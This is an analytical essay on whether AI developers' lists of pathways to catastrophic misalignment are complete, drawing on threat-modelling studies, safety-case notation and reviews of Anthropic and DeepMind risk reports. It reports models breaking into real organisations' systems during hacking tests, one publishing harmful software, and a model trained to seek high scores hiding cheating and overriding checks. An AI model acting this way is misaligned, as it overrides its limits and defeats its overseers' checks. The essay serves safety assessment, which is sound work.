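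Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, tried the method out on 57 students in the last year of a master's degree in computer science. The main results come from 41 of them, who worked in ten teams on a system for publishing newspapers online. Two of the researchers decided which threats on the checklists applied to this system, marked the teams' reports and calculated two scores:

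precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats the team should have reported

The average precision was 0.81 and the average recall 0.36. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 counting the time they spent writing them up.

The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. Scandariato and colleagues saw no threat that every team overlooked, and had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students.

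The students had the checklists in front of them, so they only had to recognise which threats applied, not think of them. The checklists were also the marking standard, so a threat missing from them did not count as overlooked. Recall of everything that could go wrong with the system may therefore have been even lower.

The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and their comments at the final exams confirmed that they didn't know how many threats they had missed. The teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them.

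Scandariato and colleagues repeated the exercise with the other 16 students on a version of the system that already had some security controls. Precision fell to 0.76 and recall to 0.31, and the teams found only 0.5 threats per hour. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) notes similar values for one variant of the method, although the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

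### Two workshops at one clinic

Healthcare has no complete list of hazards to check an analysis against, but two groups can separately list the hazards of the same process. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two such groups at a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong. The other used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), in which the group lists the ways each step could fail and scores them for likelihood and severity.

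Each group consisted of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups met on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's work. The SWIFT group listed 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group listed 72 in six hours. If we count a partial match as half, each list contained about a third of the risks on the other.

The size of the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many risks there were in total. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in the next catch have marks. If few do, the lake must hold many more. With 61 risks on one list, 72 on the other and about 23 on both, the estimate is

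61 × 72 ÷ 23 ≈ 191

Potts and colleagues used a slightly adjusted formula and estimated that there were 190 risks in total. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, which would leave about 80 that neither group had found.

The formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find and that the groups worked independently. Some risks are more obvious, and both groups will tend to list those, so the true total could well be higher than the estimate. But the two methods may have led the groups to different kinds of risk, which would make the estimate too high.

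The omissions included serious risks. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them as needing further work. The SWIFT group had listed five of these only in part and had missed the other seven.

Both groups also missed problems the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, but the diagram covered only the steps under the service's own control. The HFMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the method's structure. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

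### What carries over to AI developers

The percentages themselves don't apply to Anthropic's pilot report, because the students and clinic staff were new to the methods and had hours or days to apply them, whereas Anthropic spent months on its report. It's hard to know how much difference experience makes. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) points out that few studies look at how threat modelling works in practice.

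The threats and risks in these studies are also narrower than the pathways in a safety case. A developer is probably less likely to omit a whole pathway than a student is to omit one threat, but the developer may overlook many attack paths within a pathway it has listed. Recall doesn't measure how much risk the omissions carry, so a list with a recall of 0.36 could cover nearly all of the risk or very little of it.

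Other lessons should carry over better. People's confidence in their own list is poor evidence that it is complete, and a second team is likely to find things that the first did not. If each team independently has a 36% chance of finding any given threat, two teams will find 59% of the threats between them, and five will find 89%:

1 − 0.64^2 ≈ 0.59

1 − 0.64^5 ≈ 0.89

Extra teams help less when they all share an assumption about what to leave out. Both groups at the clinic worked from the same diagram and missed the hazards it didn't show. Two teams inside one AI company might do the same.

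A developer could also ask a language model to draft a list. These results measure how well people do, so they don't show how well a model would do. A developer could also hardly rely on the suspected model to list the routes it might take.

### An outside team's pathways for Google DeepMind

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The argument had two steps:

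1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on tests of both.

This is an inability argument, so it does not depend on a complete list of routes. DeepMind did describe three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

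In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested this argument from outside DeepMind. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft.

The reviewers brainstormed their own pathways, partly to see whether any of them did without the two abilities. They worked out four, in two classes:

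- **Precursor pathways** weaken the developer's safeguards, so that a later model can do harm.
  - A misaligned model deliberately undermines the safety and security systems it helps to build.
  - Staff come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand or properly oversee its work.
- **Harm-materialisation pathways** lead directly to severe harm.
  - A misaligned model acts on its own.
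  - An employee accidentally creates unsafe conditions, for example by giving a model far too much access.

Barrett and colleagues judged the plausibility of deliberate undermining to be low to moderate, but rising. They considered over-reliance highly plausible without strong oversight, and their examples of employee error moderately plausible. Neither over-reliance nor employee error requires the model to have stealth or situational awareness.

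Whether DeepMind should have included these two pathways depends on the scope of its safety case. Most of its paper is about scheming, and both pathways could occur without it. But the reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the top claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, DeepMind should have included both. As at the clinic, much of the difference between the lists came from what people had counted as in scope.

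#### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

DeepMind compared models with employees to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled. The reviewers looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without that skill, and gave two main examples.

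In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past the ordinary checks without anyone in the company having to hide anything, and reached a system where it could do great damage.

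CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used for severe financial harm. They set that threshold themselves because DeepMind had not said exactly what counted as severe. Both cases were accidents that people noticed quickly. They show that a single bad change can be very costly, and a misaligned model might make such a change on purpose, but they don't show that a model without much stealth could keep a longer plan going after people started looking for the cause.

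DeepMind could also reply that it meant more severe harms. In another 2025 paper, it described severe harms as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. With a high enough threshold, neither example would count. But DeepMind would then have to specify the threshold, and it would still need evidence for the comparison with employees. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning, although DeepMind had promised "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram of the argument.

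According to the reviewers, DeepMind itself raised several of the strongest objections. It acknowledged that models can act faster than people, may have more opportunities to do harm, and may face weaker oversight than employees do, but it still expected the safety case to hold for the near future. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh for a research paper.

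The reviewers also found the tests less varied than they looked. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They represented the deployed system as eleven components, and DeepMind had mostly tested only one of these, the model itself. A model with a memory, tools and access to company documents might learn things about its situation that it could not work out in a test. The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use.

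### Misalignment that spreads during deployment

A developer could list every route to harm and still misjudge the risk if the model's aims changed after testing. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such a change is the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future.

The process would start with a model that behaves well nearly all the time. One copy adopts a harmful goal in some rare situation, perhaps while working on an unusually ambitious real-world task. It then passes the goal to other copies, deliberately or not, through something they all read, such as shared code or the internet. A copy with a long-term goal would have a reason to spread it, because more copies working towards it would make success more likely.

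Tests before deployment could easily miss the first step. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes up a harmful aim in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. If the developer tests it on 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no cases. If staff then give it a million tasks, we would expect about ten. The number stays there if the aim doesn't spread, but keeps growing if each affected copy passes the aim on to more than one other.

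A model would not have to fool its testers for this to happen, because it would not have the harmful aim when they tested it. Redwood Research therefore expects spread to become possible at a lower level of ability than deliberate deception of testers. Its real-world example is xAI's model Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This shows that an odd trait can spread through what a model reads, but not that a long-term plan could spread the same way. Redwood Research thinks that is still quite unlikely, because current models are not reliable, stealthy or good enough at long-term planning.

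Most company reports did not discuss the possibility of spread. Redwood Research found nothing about it in the documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta's report on Muse Spark was better because it reached an overall judgement about loss of control, but it did not mention spread either.

The exception was Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, which has a section on what limits the spread of complex plans and of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic argued largely that the model was not careful or strategic enough to get around monitoring in this way. Redwood Research mostly agreed, but expected this argument to stop working soon. It also noted that the later sections, including the overall risk assessment, did not mention the problem again.

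Redwood Research therefore suggested adding spread as a separate pathway. Spread does not fit the existing pathway for rogue deployments, because an aim can spread between copies that are all running normally. None of the eight pathways in Anthropic's August 2026 report covers spread.

A new pathway would solve only part of the problem, because spread affects how likely a model is to attempt any harmful action and so weakens the evidence about propensity for every pathway on the list. Redwood Research's other suggestion addresses this more directly by having Anthropic assess whether a model's motives are likely to stay the same throughout its deployment, instead of assuming they will.

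### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had already published pathways for its models, so we can check whether those pathways included anything like these break-ins.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and the company disclosed a fourth incident in September. The incidents involved four different Claude models. In each case, the model's exercise was to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's systems. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a human configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into real systems instead. In one incident, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had cooperated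 with other copies, hidden its actions or pursued a goal beyond its task.

Anthropic had begun its search after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. There is no comparable OpenAI list of pathways to check that incident against.

**Anthropic's lists did not include a break-in at an unrelated company.** The first of the four incidents happened in January 2026, when Anthropic's list of nine pathways from October 2025 was current. Two of the nine concerned outside organisations, but only other AI developers and major governments. The other three incidents happened from April onwards, when Anthropic was about to drop those two pathways or had already done so. Its April threat model was about a model misusing its access within an organisation to tamper with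 that organisation's own systems or decisions.

The coverage claim was about catastrophic or significantly harmful outcomes, so this doesn't refute it. The most serious impact Anthropic identified in July was access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. But the harm was small partly by luck, since the models had not chosen their targets to avoid harm.

**Whether the threat model covered the cause depends on how the incidents are explained.** In July, Anthropic thought they were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been misled about their surroundings. Its April report had put "honest mistakes" out of scope, so on this account the cause was largely outside the threat model. By September, Anthropic instead thought that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. That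 would be in scope, as a side effect of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had also reported milder forms of both tendencies in earlier models.

**Testing had received too little attention as a setting for attacks.** In principle, any of Anthropic's pathways could begin during a test, and the April report also discussed ways of isolating models during training and testing. But in July Anthropic wrote that an exercise with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and concluded that it had to change how it modelled such threats.

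The setting mattered because the usual safeguards were off. Developers test hacking ability without them to find out what the model itself can do. Anthropic later calculated that the safeguards against hacking on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it examined closely. This gives some support to the argument that general safeguards can stop unlisted routes when they are switched on. One newer set of monitors, which review a model's work afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5.

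Tests of the models' aims had not given any warning either, because Anthropic had never thought to try an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic considers it likely that its tests still have other gaps.

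Models also targeted outsiders in a separate incident where their internet access was intentional. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given them access to the open internet for its own tests, with some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own configuration error with AISI's deliberate choice. Checking connections more carefully would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents but not AISI's.

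We can't estimate from these cases what share of catastrophic risk such lists miss. There are only a handful of incidents, none of them catastrophic, and people found them because the models left plain records of what they were doing. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but a model trying to hide its actions would be harder to find this way.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case came closer to predicting the setting. One of their examples of employee error, published on 27 April 2026, was a safety test in which staff accidentally gave a model too much access, including an open internet connection. But this was only one of several situations they described, and they expected the model to steal company secrets rather than attack strangers. The first of Anthropic's incidents had already happened three months before the reviewers'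 example was published, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

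## How does the list fit into a structured safety argument?

A list of routes, with a reason why each is unlikely to lead to harm, supports a conclusion about safety only if several further claims are true. Safety engineers draw their arguments as diagrams to make those claims visible. This is especially useful to people outside the company, who may have little to go on except the written argument. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal copy of the August 2026 report.

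### Two ways to draw an argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) grew out of work at the University of York in the 1990s. In GSN, a goal is a claim that needs support, such as "the lift is safe to load". A strategy describes how several smaller goals together support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Authors can attach context, which is background they take as given, and can put a diamond under a goal to show that they haven't finished supporting it.

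Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) comes from the London consultancy Adelard. It resembles GSN, but its later versions place more emphasis on the step from smaller claims to a larger one. An author who splits a claim into parts must also state a side claim that the parts together are enough to establish the whole, and justify it.

Neither notation guarantees that an argument is sound. An author can draw a neat diagram of a bad argument, and the diagram won't show that a claim is missing.

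### Arguing over each hazard

The commonest pattern in safety cases takes the hazards one at a time. Tim Kelly and Rob Weaver, in *The Goal Structuring Notation* (2004), illustrate it with a control system that has three hazards. Part of their diagram looks like this:

- **Goal:** The control system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - **Goal:** All identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated.
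    - **Strategy:** Argue over each identified hazard. (**Context:** the hazards come from a functional hazard analysis.)
      - **Goal:** Hazard 1 has been eliminated. **Solution:** formal verification.
      - **Goal:** Hazard 2 has a probability below one in a million per year. **Solution:** fault tree analysis.
      - **Goal:** Hazard 3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year. **Solution:** fault tree analysis.

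The top goal is about the system, but the goal beneath it is only about the *identified* hazards. If the functional hazard analysis overlooked a fourth hazard, every claim below the top goal could be true and the system could still be dangerous. The analysis appears in the diagram only as context, which GSN doesn't require to be supported. A reader who checks every goal and solution therefore won't have checked whether the list of hazards was complete.

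To close the gap, the author needs to add and support a separate goal, such as "the hazard identification was adequate". A fault tree for Hazard 2 describes the control system, but evidence for the new goal mostly describes the search: who took part, what method they used, whether they looked at accidents in similar systems, and whether a second group found anything the first had missed. In 2011, Richard Hawkins, Kelly and two colleagues proposed keeping such material in a "confidence argument" alongside the main one, with a mark in the diagram at each point where the main argument relies on it. A hazard list brought in as context would get its own mark.

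In CAE, the same gap shows up as the side claim. Someone who splits "the system is safe" into one claim per hazard has to explain why those hazards are enough, why the leftover risks are acceptable when added together, and why the hazards don't make each other worse. The last point needs its own argument for a misaligned model, since some pathways, such as code backdoors, make others easier.

### A hazard that was on the list

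Adding a claim about completeness would not have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft. It caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably collected in a bay next to one of the tanks and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air.

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, prepared most of its safety case between 2001 and 2004, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The hazard log listed the bay where the fire started, but the people who assessed that entry made basic mistakes, and nobody corrected them before the aircraft was lost.

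When BAE Systems handed over its work, more than 40% of the hazards were still "open" and more than 30% were "unclassified". In GSN, most of the goals for these hazards would have had a diamond underneath, marking them as undeveloped, instead of a solution. The ministry's team still treated the job as essentially complete, and QinetiQ, the firm that was supposed to give independent advice, did not stop them.

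Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for over 30 years. People who already believe a system is safe tend to write its safety case as a record of why they are right. He recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

The comparison with AI developers has limits, because Anthropic openly rates some of its own safeguards as weak, which is roughly the opposite of what happened with the Nimrod. Still, a pathway such as "self-exfiltration" is broad in the same way as an entry such as "fire in this bay". Listing either one shows that someone thought of the danger, but it is little evidence that the reason given for discounting it is sound.

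### Looking for reasons to doubt

One remedy for this kind of complacency is to record the doubts as well as the support. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The philosopher John Pollock used the term in his work on reasoning, and John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, later built a method for safety arguments around it. They distinguish three types, which are easy to illustrate with the warehouse lift:

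- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false: "A cabin of this model fell last year."
- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence: "The gauge in the load test was faulty."
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might be false even though the evidence is correct: "The ropes and the brake are fine, but nobody tested the beam."

A missing route is an undercutting defeater for an argument that addresses each hazard in turn. The assessments of the listed routes still stand, but the conclusion no longer follows from them. The two extra pathways that outside reviewers proposed for Google DeepMind's safety case worked in the same way, since neither cast doubt on the model's test scores.

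Goodenough and his colleagues measure confidence by how many of the known defeaters, or reasons for doubt, an author has eliminated, so eliminating four out of five gives more confidence than eliminating two. The weakness of this measure is that someone has to think of the defeaters, and a list of them can be incomplete in the same way as a list of hazards.

Assurance 2.0, a development of CAE that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out from 2020 onward, is stricter about both problems. Where possible, each step has to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims and the side claim are all true, the larger claim must be true. If an author can't make a step deductive, a claim is probably missing and the author has to find it. An argument over listed pathways would fail that test without a coverage claim.

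Assurance 2.0 also requires a team to search actively for defeaters, and either answer each one or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why it is tolerable. The team can stop when it is confident that no credible new information would change the decision. A careful team might meet this standard for a control system with a well-understood job. The standard is very demanding for a misaligned model, because a pathway nobody has thought of is the sort of new information that would change the decision, and its credibility is hard to judge before someone finds it.

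Anthropic's reports include something close to a list of defeaters. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed 13 claims that the assessment relied on, each with an example of what would call it into question. For instance, the claim that ordinary security measures make it difficult to copy out the weights would be in doubt if a model of similar ability turned out to be able to do it. The coverage claim was not among the 13, nor was it among the 13 such claims in the earlier report on Opus 4. An obvious defeater for the coverage claim would have been a serious incident that ran through no listed pathway and that the existing safeguards did not stop.

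### How Anthropic has worded the coverage claim

Anthropic has stated the coverage claim in several ways, and the differences affect what evidence it needs.

| Report | What Anthropic claimed |
|---|---|
| October 2025, before the pathways | The pathways are "sufficiently representative": a strong case against each gives reasonably high assurance overall |
| October 2025, after the pathways | The evidence and considerations in the report largely mitigate any sabotage pathway that poses severe risks |
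| February 2026, after the pathways | The listed pathways, and others that similar mitigations address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk |
| August 2026, Claim 7 | "Threat modeling is sufficient" |

The first version treats the nine pathways as a sample. If the safeguards and the evidence about the model's aims hold up against nine varied pathways, they will probably hold up against others. This inference works only if the nine resemble the missing pathways, so its support should come from how varied the nine are and how they were chosen.

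The second version comes at the end of the same report, where Anthropic wrote that there were "many other avenues" to catastrophe and that nobody understood them deeply. Anthropic said it was not arguing that its list was sufficient, and presented the new claim as narrower. In one respect the claim is stronger, because it applies to *any* pathway that poses severe risks, whether or not it resembles those on the list. But it hardly depends on the list, and the evidence for it would have to be general, such as evidence that the model has no harmful aims.

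In February, Anthropic kept the "sufficiently representative" wording at the start and the disclaimer at the end, but replaced the second version with the third. The third version allows some gaps because it claims only a vast majority. It also gives a reviewer a definite target, which is any pathway that carries a good deal of risk and that the existing mitigations do not address.

Six months later, the title of Claim 7 included the word "sufficient", which Anthropic had twice declined to use of its list. This may not be a direct reversal, because threat modelling might include more than the list. Making the premise a separate claim is still an improvement, and is roughly what Kelly's pattern or Assurance 2.0 would require. A reader can now reject Claim 7 while accepting everything Anthropic argues about the eight pathways.

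### The August 2026 sum

In the August report, Anthropic treats risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides this into three parts:

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk + engineered risk

Listed risk comes through one of the eight pathways, and unlisted risk comes through any other. Both cover only misalignment that arises by itself during training or use. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that someone creates on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data to give the model a hidden aim. The three parts don't overlap, and they leave nothing out because unlisted risk serves as the "other" entry. Claim 7 is the argument that unlisted risk is small.

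Stating the parts as amounts also avoids a problem with the February wording, which says the list covers a vast *majority* of the risk. Better safeguards on the listed pathways could make that claim false, because they raise the unlisted share of the risk, but a claim that unlisted risk is low would still be true.

Anthropic next splits the listed risk by kind of misalignment. It counts misalignment as known if there is reason to think that it probably exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent if it needs conditions so narrow that testing could plausibly miss it. For each kind, according to thezvi, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

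risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

The numbered claims each cover one or more of these factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
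| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm (Claim 4) | Low, taken together with chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

This layout shows how different the three arguments are. For known misalignment, Anthropic accepts that it happens and argues that it does little damage. For pervasive misalignment, it relies almost entirely on arguing that the problem is absent. When three factors are multiplied, one very small factor is enough to make the product small, but the argument then depends entirely on that factor.

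In Claim 5, Anthropic's argument about reversible harm, leaving aside diffuse sandbagging, has four steps. A model set on causing harm would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, monitoring would catch at least one, and Anthropic could then limit the damage. The argument needs all four steps to hold, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

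thezvi calls the formulas accounting identities, true by definition but hard to use, because nobody can measure the terms. They can also mislead if someone estimates each factor separately. The third factor has to be the share of harm left unmitigated *given that the misalignment has occurred*. If severe, pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, it has already got past Anthropic's tests, so there is less reason to expect monitoring to catch it. thezvi rejects Claim 6 for this reason, while noting that "somewhat likely" is not a strong claim.

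Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Claim 1 in the report is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without getting caught. Suppose there is a 90% chance that this is true of a particular model. If it is true, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 0.1%, and safeguards would miss 10% of the resulting harm. If it is false, the figures are 2% and 80%. Averaging each factor separately gives 0.29% and 17%, and multiplying these gives about 0.05%. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

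0.9 × 0.1% × 10% + 0.1 × 2% × 80% ≈ 0.17%

The true figure is more than three times as high, because safeguards work less well in the situation where misalignment is more likely. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. In a diagram, Claim 1 would be a single box supporting several branches, and the branches would look more independent than they are.

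Because the total risk is a sum, it can't be smaller than any of its parts, and Anthropic rates engineered risk as "low" in Claim 8. thezvi points out that this alone rules out a total of "very low", however good the arguments about the eight pathways are. Anthropic argues for Claim 8 on the grounds that it would be hard to plant a capable hidden aim without someone noticing, and that few people would want the catastrophe that might follow. thezvi objects to the second reason because someone could tamper with a model for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

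### What Claim 7 rests on

Claim 7 takes up about two pages of Anthropic's 186-page report, compared with about nine for Claim 1. Readers have summarised its support as two points. First, Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. Second, for each pathway, Anthropic has a strong case that the model is unlikely to take it, or that Anthropic would notice and contain the attempt.

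The second part is about listed risk, so it can't show that unlisted risk is low unless the eight pathways are representative of the rest. That leaves the first part, which amounts to saying that Anthropic did its best. Failing to think of a ninth pathway is some evidence that there isn't an important one, and this evidence is stronger if a search would have been likely to find it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one such pathway exists and a 50% chance that none does. Suppose also that a team has a 36% chance of finding the pathway if it exists, which was the average recall of the students in the STRIDE experiment. If one team finds nothing, the chance that there is no such pathway rises only from 50% to 61%. If five independent teams find nothing, it rises to 90%.

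Anthropic may search much better than students do, so those figures are not estimates for Anthropic. They show what information would turn "we did our best" into evidence: how many people searched, how independently they worked, how many candidates they considered and rejected, and how often they found something new towards the end. Some reliance on best efforts is unavoidable, as it was for the Reactor Safety Study, but that study's reviewers could also cite years of reactor operation.

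thezvi considers the list useful and necessary but not sufficient for the role Anthropic gives it. One complaint is about a pattern of reasoning that recurs in the report. Anthropic takes the clearest form of a danger, finds that this form would require something the model lacks, and concludes that the danger as a whole is unlikely. For example, the clearest way for a model to escape might take a long and careful plan. A model that plans badly is then unlikely to escape *that way*, but it might still blunder out through an open connection, as several models did during the tests of 2026.

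thezvi also argues that the eight pathways would count for more as a "held out test set", a term from machine learning for examples that developers keep aside until they have finished building a system. If Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight routes in mind, it is not surprising that the safeguards deal with them. A better test would be to design the safeguards first and then try them against routes that the designers had never seen.

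Even then, eight is a small sample. Suppose that someone drew eight routes at random from all the possible ones, and the safeguards stopped every one. With 95% confidence, we could conclude only that the safeguards would fail on no more than 31% of routes:

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

With 50 routes, the limit would fall to about 6%. A misaligned model would not pick its route at random, so the share of routes it could use matters less than whether it could find a usable one.

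The coverage claim also affects the listed risk. Claim 5.3 concerns irreversible harm, which Anthropic narrows to two pathways, self-exfiltration and rogue deployment. Anthropic argues that it would catch and contain both. According to thezvi, it supports this partly by pointing to Claim 7. If so, an overlooked route to irreversible harm would undermine two branches of the argument. The four headings in Anthropic's section on limitations cover covert capabilities, sudden changes with scale, models recognising tests, and context-dependent misalignment, but not missing pathways.

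### What the list adds to general evidence

Suppose a developer lists eight pathways and shows that the chance of catastrophe through each is at most 0.1%. The chance of catastrophe through any of the eight is then at most 0.8%, whether or not the pathways are independent. This bound doesn't cover unlisted pathways, and the risk from those could be zero or 20%.

Evidence about propensity can bound that unlisted risk. Suppose the developer also has good evidence that the model has at most a 1% chance of ever attempting serious harm, by any route. If only deliberate attempts matter, the total risk is then at most 1%, even if every attempt succeeded and nobody had made a list.

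The list starts to support the argument when the developer knows something about how likely an attack is to succeed. If a model trying to cause harm would have at most a 10% chance of succeeding through each listed pathway, we get the 0.1% we started with (1% × 10%). The table varies these figures and adds an assumed chance that the model would succeed through an unlisted pathway.

| Chance that the model attempts harm | Chance of success, each listed pathway | Chance of success, any unlisted route | Listed risk, at most | Unlisted risk | Total, at most |
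|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 20% | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The first two rows have the same listed risk, 0.8%, but the second has ten times as much unlisted risk, which a report giving only the 0.8% would hide. The low figure in the first row comes mainly from the model's aims, which apply to every pathway, while the figure in the second depends more on safeguards for the listed pathways.

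In the first row, the list doesn't lower the 1% limit already set by the evidence about propensity. It helps in the third row, where strong safeguards on the listed pathways bring the total down to 0.28%, most of which comes from unlisted pathways. To reach the last row, the developer would need safeguards that also work against pathways it hasn't thought of.

Several of Anthropic's arguments about propensity aren't about a particular pathway, so they can lower the estimated risk from unlisted pathways in this way. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6's training gave it little incentive to seek power. As a rough check, it had the earlier model Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for such incentives. The scoring failed to run on a small minority of environments. None of the others scored above 18, and the highest scores went to environments for solving maths problems. This check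 relies on one model's judgement of another's training, and Anthropic described it as an attempt to quantify its researchers' intuition.

Anthropic had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its usual training did not readily make models consistently or subtly misaligned. In one experiment, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, and they then needed a good deal of further training to stop the model from readily confessing it. The models in these studies were mostly less capable than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic treated the results as only some evidence.

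thezvi describes a newer, less reassuring experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores. The model became much better at spotting when it was being graded, and if told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the check. It still looked well behaved when nothing suggested a grader. A developer that tested it only in those settings would have concluded that it had little propensity for misconduct.

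Anthropic's wording also limits Claims 3 and 4, which are about "severe" misalignment. By the definition that thezvi reproduces, misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. A tendency that could cause a catastrophe only by an unlisted route would not count as severe, so both claims could be true of a model that had it. Much of the evidence for the claims is broader than their wording and would probably have revealed such a tendency, but on a strict reading, applying the conclusions to unlisted risks requires a further argument.

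For unlisted routes, as for listed ones, general evidence is most reassuring about those that require frequent or complex misbehaviour. It already suggests that a model is fairly unlikely to carry out an unknown plan requiring months of careful work, but it does not suggest the same about a single easy action with a large and lasting effect. A developer looking for missing entries would therefore do best to start with such actions.

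## Who checks the list, and how long does it stay valid?

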